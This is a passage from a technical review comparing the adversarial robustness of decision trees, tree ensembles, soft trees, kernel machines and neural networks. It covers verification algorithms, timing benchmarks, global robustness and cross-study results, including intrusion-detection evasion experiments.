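The other is that soft trees can represent non-convex functions, which are hard to optimize even without many separate boxes. Good shows this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, one can build a soft tree with the output

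3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ + x₁(x₁ − 1) + x₂(x₂ − 1) + x₃(x₃ − 1)

where each x is between 0 and 1 and the region requires 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≤ 8. Each of the last three terms is negative unless its x is exactly 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach 8 only if every number is entirely in or out of the sum and the chosen numbers add up to 8, as 3 and 5 do. With a target of 7, the output would always stay below 7. A fast verifier would thus solve subset-sum problems quickly too, and subset-sum is itself NP-complete. Ordinary tree ensembles and networks with piecewise-linear activations present only the first difficulty.

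### Complete in finite precision

A verifier is sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always reaches an answer. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that dividing a problem into parts does not guarantee completeness, even if the bounds on every part are sound. Good therefore proves separately that, for any tolerance above zero, a finite number of divisions brings the bounds within that tolerance of the true maximum.

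With exact real numbers, the algorithm might never stop. The parabola tree's output never exceeds 0.25, but the upper bounds are 0.64, 0.4, 0.325, 0.2875 and so on, and never reach 0.25, so the algorithm would keep cutting forever without proving the property. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the difference between the upper bound and 0.25 eventually becomes too small to represent and the algorithm stops. "Complete in finite precision" refers to this guarantee of stopping. It gives no useful bound on the running time, and rounding errors could affect the answer if the true maximum is that close to the limit being checked.

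### Time to find the smallest perturbation

Good tested the algorithm on ten public data sets. For each, Good trained an ordinary tree, made its splits soft, and then adjusted them by gradient descent so that they could combine features. The task was to find the smallest L∞ perturbation for each of 100 test inputs, to within 0.001, by checking robustness at different radii. Good allowed an hour per input.

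One baseline used the same bounds but a cutting rule from ReluVal, a neural-network verifier. This rule halves the range of the feature that seems to affect the output most. The other baseline was Z3. The table gives results for piecewise-linear splits, which all three methods can handle.

| Data set | Features | Labels | Nodes | Good's method, median time | Good's method, unsolved of 100 | ReluVal's cuts, unsolved | Z3, unsolved |
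|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 s | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Sylva | 216 | 2 | 25 | 103 s | 2 | 97 | 100 |
| Robot navigation | 24 | 4 | 33 | 5 s | 0 | 33 | 74 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 2 | 39 | 16 s | 0 | 3 | 94 |
| Helena | 27 | 100 | 49 | 76 s | 1 | 42 | 52 |
| Telescope | 11 | 2 | 57 | 11 s | 0 | 43 | 94 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 6 | 107 | 48 s | 0 | 91 | 97 |
| Texture | 40 | 11 | 163 | 196 s | 3 | 92 | 100 |
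| Japanese vowels | 14 | 9 | 251 | 25 s | 0 | 61 | 96 |
| Hill-valley | 100 | 2 | 305 | 15 s | 0 | 99 | 100 |

In total, Good's method failed on 6 of the 1,000 inputs, compared with 566 for ReluVal's cuts and 819 for Z3. All but one of the failures were timeouts. The choice of cut matters a great deal, probably because these splits can depend on many features at once, so halving the range of one feature may hardly narrow a node's splitting value.

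Z3 was also slower on the inputs it could solve, averaging 328 seconds on shuttle compared with 4.5 seconds for Good's method. Z3 cannot handle sigmoid splits, while Good's method solved 987 of the 1,000 inputs with them.

The number of nodes does not predict the running time well. The hill-valley tree has 12 times as many nodes as the sylva tree but took about a seventh of the time, perhaps because sylva has more features. A few hard inputs can also dominate the average. For satellite images, the mean was 146 seconds, three times the median.

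These times could probably be lower, since Good ran the algorithm without parallel processing and used an optimization package about twice as slow as some alternatives. The comparison with the baselines is weaker evidence of the method's merit, because neither baseline was designed for soft trees. The hill-valley and helena trees were inaccurate, with test accuracies of 66% and 28%, so their times may not be typical of more accurate models.

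### Global robustness

All the robustness measures so far start from a particular input. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a verifier for neural networks, also describes global adversarial robustness, which covers all inputs at once. In Good's version, a model is globally robust for given values of δ and ε if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ in the region,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ε

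The definition compares scores because any model that predicts more than one label assigns different labels to some inputs that are arbitrarily close together. An ordinary tree with pure leaves still fails the definition for any ε below 1, because its scores jump at the thresholds, but a soft tree can satisfy it.

To compare two inputs, Good joins them into one input with twice as many features. One copy of the tree takes the first half as input, another takes the second half, and the verifier checks the difference between their outputs. A soft tree can represent this difference with a node that averages the two copies, after the leaf values are doubled in both and their signs reversed in one. Requiring x and x′ to be within δ of each other defines a convex region of the joined input, so the same algorithm applies.

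Checking global robustness requires a much larger search than checking local robustness, because it covers twice as many features and the whole input space. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the Reluplex verifier could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

Good tested the ten trees with sigmoid splits, using δ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 standard deviations under L∞, and ε values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Of the 160 tests, 94 finished within an hour. All 40 tests at δ = 1 finished, but more than half of those at each smaller δ timed out. Tests took longest near the boundary between robust and non-robust settings. For the shuttle tree at δ = 0.001, the time rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.8 to 31 minutes at ε = 0.2. None of the more complex trees was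 robust for both a large δ and a small ε. This is unsurprising, because their training did not aim for robustness.

A tree that is easy to check locally can be hard to check globally. The robot-navigation tree took a median of 8 seconds in the local test with sigmoid splits, but 11 of its 16 global tests timed out. Good suggests that the tree may be complicated in places far from any data, which matter only for global robustness. The Helena tree took a median of 90 seconds in the local test, but every global test finished within 85 seconds. Its scores are spread over 100 labels, so they may never change by as much as the tested values of ε.

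The definition of global robustness has a weakness. Changing the leaf values of a two-leaf tree from 0 and 1 to 0.45 and 0.55 doesn't change any label, but no two scores can then differ by more than 0.1. The tree is now globally robust at ε = 0.1 for any δ, although its labels are as easy to flip as before.

A global test can also fail because of one pair of inputs that would never occur in practice. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) address a related problem for ordinary ensembles in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. They choose some features, such as age or gender, and estimate how many boxes of the input space contain inputs whose score can change by more than a set margin when only those features change. The count fell when they trained the ensembles with more regularization. However, a box with no data counts as much as one with thousands of people.

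### Whether the algorithm applies to KDDTs

In a KDDT, the splitting value at a node depends on earlier splits on the same feature. If those splits have limited the feature to values between l and u, a split at t sends right the share

[K(u; x) − K(t; x)] / [K(u; x) − K(l; x)]

where K(t; x) is again the probability that the kernel assigns to values up to t. Good concludes that the algorithm does not cover KDDTs because of this dependence, and that adapting it remains an unsolved problem.

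The algorithm still works for some KDDTs. If no path tests the same feature twice, as in the three-leaf example tree, the share is 1 − K(t; x). For a box or Gaussian kernel, this share depends only on x − t and never falls as x rises, which is all the algorithm requires.

Repeated features also seem less of an obstacle than Good suggests. After training, l, t and u are fixed numbers, so each share depends on a single feature of the input. For box and Gaussian kernels, it never falls as that feature rises, because moving the kernel to the right puts relatively more weight on the higher values between l and u. For example, suppose the first split is at 0.5, the left child splits at 0.3, and the kernel is a box of half-width 0.2. The left child sends 50% of what it receives to the right when x is 0.3, 80% when x is 0.45, and 100% when x is 0.6. The two ends of the feature's range therefore give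 the lowest and highest splitting values, and the bounds from leaves to root remain valid. (If none of the kernel lies between l and u, the node has no weight and its splitting value does not matter.)

Good allows a different splitting function at each node, so this stays close to the original method. But the experiments did not include KDDTs, and the checks might be slow with wide kernels.

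## How tree models compare with each other and with other classifiers

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they use the same data, norm, radius, feature scaling and kind of measurement. On the boosted 2-or-6 model described earlier, an attack overstated the average r* by a factor of more than two, so comparing one model's attack result with another's exact result can be very misleading. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

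### The 2015 digit benchmark

In an early comparison, Kantchelian and colleagues trained several classifiers on 11,876 images of 2s and 6s and chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change, as measured by each of the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances, that flips the prediction.

| Model | Test error | How they found the smallest change |
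|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact solver |
| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Logistic regression, with an L1 or an L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact solver |
| Maximum of 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | attack |
| Support vector machine with an RBF kernel | 0.25% | attack |

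Both tree ensembles were the least robust classifiers under all four norms. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the neural network did about as well as the maximum of linear classifiers. Logistic regression was more fragile with the L1 penalty than with the L2 penalty, because the L1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels. The paper plots the distances without listing them, but Chen and colleagues calculated an average of 0.064 for a similar boosted model, or about 16 of 255 grey levels.

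The comparison with the linear models is the most reliable, because the solver found the exact minimum distance for both them and the tree models. Logistic regression made six times as many errors as the boosted trees, but an attacker had to change its inputs more to fool it. The comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is less reliable because their distances are only upper bounds, and a better attack might have moved them down the ranking.

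Only one model in the benchmark, the adversarially boosted one, was trained for robustness. It appeared to gain robustness under L0 but lost it under the other three norms. Later training methods increased a boosted model's average r* on these digits almost fivefold under L∞, so the ranking is weak evidence of how robust trees can be.

### Tree ensembles that held up against attack

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking on network traffic. Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and a transformer to detect attacks in a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 data set, where each input summarizes one network connection, or flow. Each detector raises an alarm when a flow's score exceeds a threshold that about 1% of harmless flows also exceed. The attacker alters a malicious flow to try to bring its score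 below that threshold.

The attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features. These describe the traffic the attacker's machine sends, such as packet counts, sizes and timing, plus some totals for the whole flow. The victim's replies, protocol fields and TCP flags stayed fixed. Zaro put the features on a logarithmic scale before standardizing them, so an L∞ radius of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by up to about 1.9, and a radius of 0.5 by up to about 5.

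The table shows the share of malicious flows that each model still detected at radius 0.5.

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Query attack | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Gradient attack | not applicable | not applicable | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Search around tree thresholds | 99.3% | 99.2% | not applicable | not applicable |
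| Exact check | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% | not applicable | not applicable |

The query attack is the fairest comparison because Zaro ran it on all four models. It goes through the features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by the full radius, and keeps any change that lowers the score. The convolutional network detected 96.7% of flows after random changes of the same size, which again shows that random tests are a poor guide to the worst case. At radius 0.2, the networks did much better under the query attack, at 90.9% and 94.6%.

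An attack that tries only the two ends of a feature's range can miss a leaf box in the middle. Zaro therefore also tested values on either side of the trees' thresholds, and then ran the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows per attack type in each of five runs. For nearly all of these flows, the solver proved that no allowed combination of changes could avoid the alarm. It found 55 successful evasions. The table gives ranges because the solver left another 49 flows undecided.

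The exact check rules out a weak search as the reason for the trees' high scores, but it does not show what would happen if the other 40 features could change. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that many of the trees' splits use those fixed features. TREANT gained part of its robustness in a similar way, by avoiding features the attacker controlled. All four models faced the same restrictions, so the comparison is fair for this threat model, but it may not hold for measurement noise that affects every feature.

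Most of the altered flows had inconsistent features. For example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes divided by the duration. Recalculating such features after every step made no significant difference to the query attack at radius 0.5. The ranking also held on later traffic, where the lowest detection rates at radii up to 0.2 were 98.5% for the forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the convolutional network.

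A model could be robust to altered versions of known attacks and still fail to recognize new types. When Zaro left a whole type of attack out of training, average detection of that type was 76.2% for the forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for the convolutional network and 22.8% for the transformer. The forest and XGBoost differed this much even though they had been equally robust to altered versions of known attacks, at 99.7%.

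### Tree ensembles that failed under random search

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested random forests and XGBoost on four other security data sets and found both highly vulnerable. The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3. Without an attack, all eight models were at least 96% accurate.

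| Data set | Forest: ZOO, HopSkipJump, Square Attack | XGBoost: ZOO, HopSkipJump, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 91.5%, 80.5%, 79.3% | 98.0%, 65.3%, 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 80.6%, 84.4%, 18.4% | 88.6%, 80.6%, 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 67.9%, 51.7%, 48.2% | 97.3%, 51.6%, 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 65.4%, 61.9%, 49.2% | 99.7%, 89.4%, 43.8% |

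XGBoost's apparent, almost perfect robustness under ZOO is an artefact of the attack. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly, and that gradient is zero inside a leaf box. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps on the phishing data made no difference. ZOO worked better on forests, perhaps because their many deep trees have more thresholds for a small change to cross.

Square Attack, which needs no gradient, makes random changes to the input and keeps those that increase the model's error. With only 150 queries per input, it was the strongest attack on every model in the table, so its figures are the most informative. Under this attack, the forest was more robust than XGBoost on three data sets, but the difference was large only on phishing. On UNSW-NB15 the forest did worse, and its accuracy fell to almost zero at radii above 0.167.

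Adding Square Attack examples to the training data helped the weakest models most. XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing rose from 37.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The forest became slightly less robust on the same data, and its average accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.0%.

The study also includes a neural network, which averaged 61.0% on phishing under its strongest gradient attack. This is between the results for XGBoost and the forest, but the three figures cannot be used to rank the models because Rajhans and Khawarev attacked the network with different methods and on a different sample.

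### Why the two security studies disagree

Both findings can be correct, because Zaro proved that almost no evasions exist for the sampled flows under a restricted threat model, while Rajhans and Khawarev found real misclassifications under a much looser one. The studies also use different data, and several other differences between them probably favour Zaro's trees.

Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker change every feature, including protocol codes and the victim's replies, so a tree has no unchangeable features to split on for protection.

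They also don't require altered inputs to be valid. An attack can change a count of three packets to 2.9, which is enough to cross a threshold just below three. Zaro, by contrast, kept whole-number features whole. For yes-or-no features, the exact position of the threshold could matter a great deal. These features have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the attack can move them by at most 0.15. That is too little to cross a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, but enough to cross one right next to 0 or 1. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the position depends on the software, and neither security study reports it.

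Scaling may be just as important. Suppose most flows carry less than 10,000 bytes, but a few huge transfers raise the standard deviation to a million. A change of 0.3 standard deviations would then be 300,000 bytes, enough to cross every threshold that separates ordinary flows. Zaro's logarithmic scale prevents this, even though its radius of 0.5 looks larger than 0.3.

The two studies also count different errors. Zaro's attacker must bring a malicious flow below a low alarm threshold, while Rajhans and Khawarev count any change from a correct label to a wrong one, including false alarms on harmless traffic. Running Zaro's exact check with all 82 features free to change would show how much of the difference in results comes from the fixed features, but neither study includes this test.

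### Robust training methods on equal terms

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on the same six data sets, using the L∞ radii described earlier. They tuned every method, including its training radius, for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy. The table gives the median adversarial accuracy over seven runs and the time to train the final model. A dash means the method did not finish in time or had other problems.

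| Method | Wine | Malware | Ionosphere | German credit | Fraud | Adult | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 86% | 41% | 83% | 70% | 10% | 84% | 0.04–0.6 s |
| Forest trained on random noise | 84% | – | 88% | 50% | – | – | 0.1–1.7 s |
| Four-case forest | 88% | 57% | 88% | 71% | 73% | 85% | 0.2–4 s |
| GROOT forest | 86% | 58% | 92% | 69% | 76% | 84% | 0.4–3 s |
| TREANT forest | 77% | – | 88% | 66% | – | – | 9–48 min |
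| Ordinary boosting | 84% | 45% | 80% | 66% | 3% | 81% | 0.1–2 s |
| Four-case boosting | 87% | 46% | 80% | 70% | 41% | 85% | 0.2–14 s |
| Robust boosted stumps | 83% | 60% | 90% | 72% | 78% | 85% | 11 s–47 min |

The methods differ most on the fraud and malware data. On fraud, the GROOT forest and the ordinary forest both had 77% accuracy without an attack, and the GROOT forest lost only one point under attack. The robust stumps had 78% accuracy with or without an attack. Most of the other differences are small. The wine test set has about 36 inputs, so a single prediction changes accuracy by almost three percentage points. On German credit, always predicting the majority class would score about 70%, so none of the methods shows much useful robustness there.

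Training on random noise did not protect against the worst case. On the German credit dataset, it gave the highest accuracy without an attack (78%) and the lowest adversarial accuracy (50%).

Gerlach and colleagues recommend GROOT and four-case forests because they are robust and train quickly. They could not explain why four-case boosting helped so little. Chen and colleagues, using different radii and tuning, had found that four-case boosting increased the average r* on every data set where they could calculate it.

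Models from ordinary and four-case boosting were the fastest to verify, while ordinary, GROOT and four-case forests took about ten times as long. GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, but verifying robust stumps took only about a tenth of their training time. This matters during tuning, when every candidate model must be both trained and verified. Gerlach and colleagues used the general integer program to verify all the models. Boosted stumps have a much faster exact check under L∞, so verifying them should take less time than it did in this comparison.

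Neither ordinary forests nor ordinary boosting is consistently more robust than the other. The forest had higher adversarial accuracy than ordinary boosting on five of these six data sets, but Zaro found almost no difference, and the results of Rajhans and Khawarev varied with the data.

### Forests and their single trees

Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether a forest is more robust than its individual trees. If an odd number of trees vote with equal weight and all classify an input correctly, the forest's r* is at least the median r* of its trees, under any norm. This is because an attacker has to flip more than half of the trees to change the result, and a change smaller than the median r* flips fewer than half. In the example with three compatible stumps, the forest's r* equals the median.

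This advantage shrinks when the trees disagree. If only two of the three stumps are correct, flipping the weaker of those two is enough to change the forest's vote. The guarantee also compares a forest only with its own trees. A single tree trained separately on all the data may have fewer thresholds or leave more room around the points.

Vos and Verwer's relabelling experiments, which used the same ten data sets for every model, gave mixed results for forests and single trees. Before relabelling, ordinary and GROOT forests both averaged about two percentage points less adversarial accuracy than single trees of the same kind. After relabelling, both kinds of forest were slightly ahead on average. These are exact results under L∞, where an attacker can push all the features towards thresholds at once.

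Boosting has no consistent advantage either. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, robust single trees had a larger average r* than robust boosted models on the breast-cancer and diabetes data. But the averages exclude misclassified inputs, and the single tree was almost ten percentage points less accurate on diabetes.

Ensembles have a clearer advantage when an attacker can change only a few features. With one feature changed on the sensorless data, a seven-tree ensemble's adversarial accuracy was about five percentage points higher than a single tree's. A forest can base its predictions on many features, while a single path through a tree may depend on very few. A forest is a reasonable choice for accuracy, but the evidence does not support choosing one for L∞ robustness alone.

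### Trees that disagree with the best tree

Many different trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this variety offers some protection. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best model's. For sparse decision trees, where the objective penalizes extra leaves, software can list the whole set.

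A single sparse tree can be very easy to attack. Suppose its first split tests one yes-or-no feature, and one branch ends in a leaf labeled A. An attacker can send any input to that leaf by changing that feature. If half the inputs belong to class B, adversarial accuracy cannot exceed 50% when the attacker can change one feature (an L0 radius of 1). Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for rule lists, which are trees with a leaf at every level.

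In the main experiment, they made adversarial examples for the best tree and gave them to the others in the set. Trees that labelled more of the original data differently from the best tree were also more accurate on these examples. A simple bound explains why some disagreement is necessary. If H is the share of the adversarial examples on which two trees disagree, then

| error of tree 1 − error of tree 2 | ≤ H

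If the best tree gets 60% of the adversarial examples wrong and another tree disagrees with it on only 10% of them, the other tree must get at least 50% wrong. If there are only two labels and every example fools the best tree, the other tree is correct exactly when it disagrees with the best tree, so its accuracy equals H, the share of adversarial examples on which the two disagree. Since these results follow from arithmetic, the more informative finding is that disagreement on ordinary data predicts disagreement on the adversarial examples.

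Hsu and colleagues propose switching to a different tree after detecting an attack, which avoids retraining. This protects against existing adversarial examples but does not increase the new tree's r*, and an attacker who learns about the switch can attack the new tree directly. Attacking several trees at once is harder because it takes more computation, and there may be no change that fools all of them. However, in their experiments, an attacker could reconstruct the training data more accurately as the number and variety of published trees increased.

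This kind of disagreement differs from robustness as the other comparisons measure it. A fair comparison with GROOT, for instance, would attack each tree in the set separately and report that tree's adversarial accuracy.

### Kernel machines as an outside comparison

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel machines with neural networks. Their kernels are similarity functions, unlike the probability distributions in a KDDT. A kernel machine calculates

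f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i)

where K(x, x_i) measures how similar the input is to training point x_i and the weights α_i come from training. With a Gaussian kernel, the output changes smoothly as the input moves.

On most of the image data sets, kernel machines kept more of their accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks than networks with ordinary training, and in some cases more than networks trained to resist attacks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel had 73.4% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. A support vector machine with the same type of kernel had only 16.2%, so a smooth kernel does not by itself make a classifier robust.

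All these figures come from attacks, so the true adversarial accuracy could be lower. Yadav and colleagues also used a black-box attack to check whether misleading gradients had inflated the results. They found this problem in one type of approximate kernel machine, but not in the others.

The study includes no trees. Its results agree with Kantchelian and colleagues' finding that a support vector machine with a smooth kernel was harder to fool than a neural network, but that comparison also relied on attacks. The fashion images would allow a fair test against robustly trained trees. On those images, boosted trees trained on the worst-case bound had 76.8% certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.1.

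### Comparisons that are still missing

The most useful missing comparisons are of KDDTs with robustly trained trees and with ordinary random forests. Good measured certified accuracy under L1 and L2, while most work on robustly trained trees uses L∞, and Good did not include ordinary random forests.

The published results allow one indirect comparison between the bound-trained boosted trees and KDDTs. A change is never larger under L∞ than under L1 or L2, so a model that withstands every L∞ change of up to 0.3 also withstands every L1 or L2 change of up to 0.25. The boosted trees had 96.2% adversarial accuracy on 2s and 6s at an L∞ radius of 0.3, so they have at least 96.2% at L1 and L2 radii of 0.25, where the KDDTs had certified accuracies of 97.0% and 97.3%. All of these figures are lower bounds, so they do not show which model is more robust. The boosted trees' 96.2% also covers changes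 of up to 0.3 in every pixel at once, and no one has published a KDDT result for that test.

A direct test would be easy to run because KDDTs without smoothing at prediction time can be checked under L∞ with the same fast, exact method as GROOT trees, and the integer program can handle many ordinary forests.

The last column of the table lists comparisons for which none of the studies discussed here provides a matched test.

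| Model family | What researchers measured | Type of evidence | Matched test still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single trees | r* and adversarial accuracy, mainly L∞ | exact check | their own forests under L1 and L2 |
| Robustly trained single trees | adversarial accuracy under L∞ | exact check | KDDTs |
| Ordinary forests and boosted trees | r* and adversarial accuracy under several norms | exact check, certificate or attack | KDDTs |
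| Robustly trained ensembles | adversarial accuracy, mainly L∞ | exact check or certificate | KDDT forests; kernel machines |
| Large-spread ensembles | adversarial accuracy under all four norms | exact check | robustly trained ensembles at the same radius |
| Smoothed stumps | certified accuracy under L1 and L2 | certificate | ordinary forests |
| KDDTs and KDDT forests | certified accuracy under L1 and L2; accuracy under random noise | certificate; noise experiments | ordinary forests; robustly trained trees |
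| Other soft trees | r* under L∞, mainly to time the verifier | exact check to within 0.001 | hard trees of similar accuracy |
| Near-optimal sparse trees | accuracy on examples made for the best tree | transferred attack | robustly trained trees, with a separate attack on each tree |
| Kernel machines | accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks | attack | robustly trained tree ensembles |
| Neural networks for intrusion detection | detection rate under L∞ attacks | attack | robustly trained tree ensembles on the same traffic |
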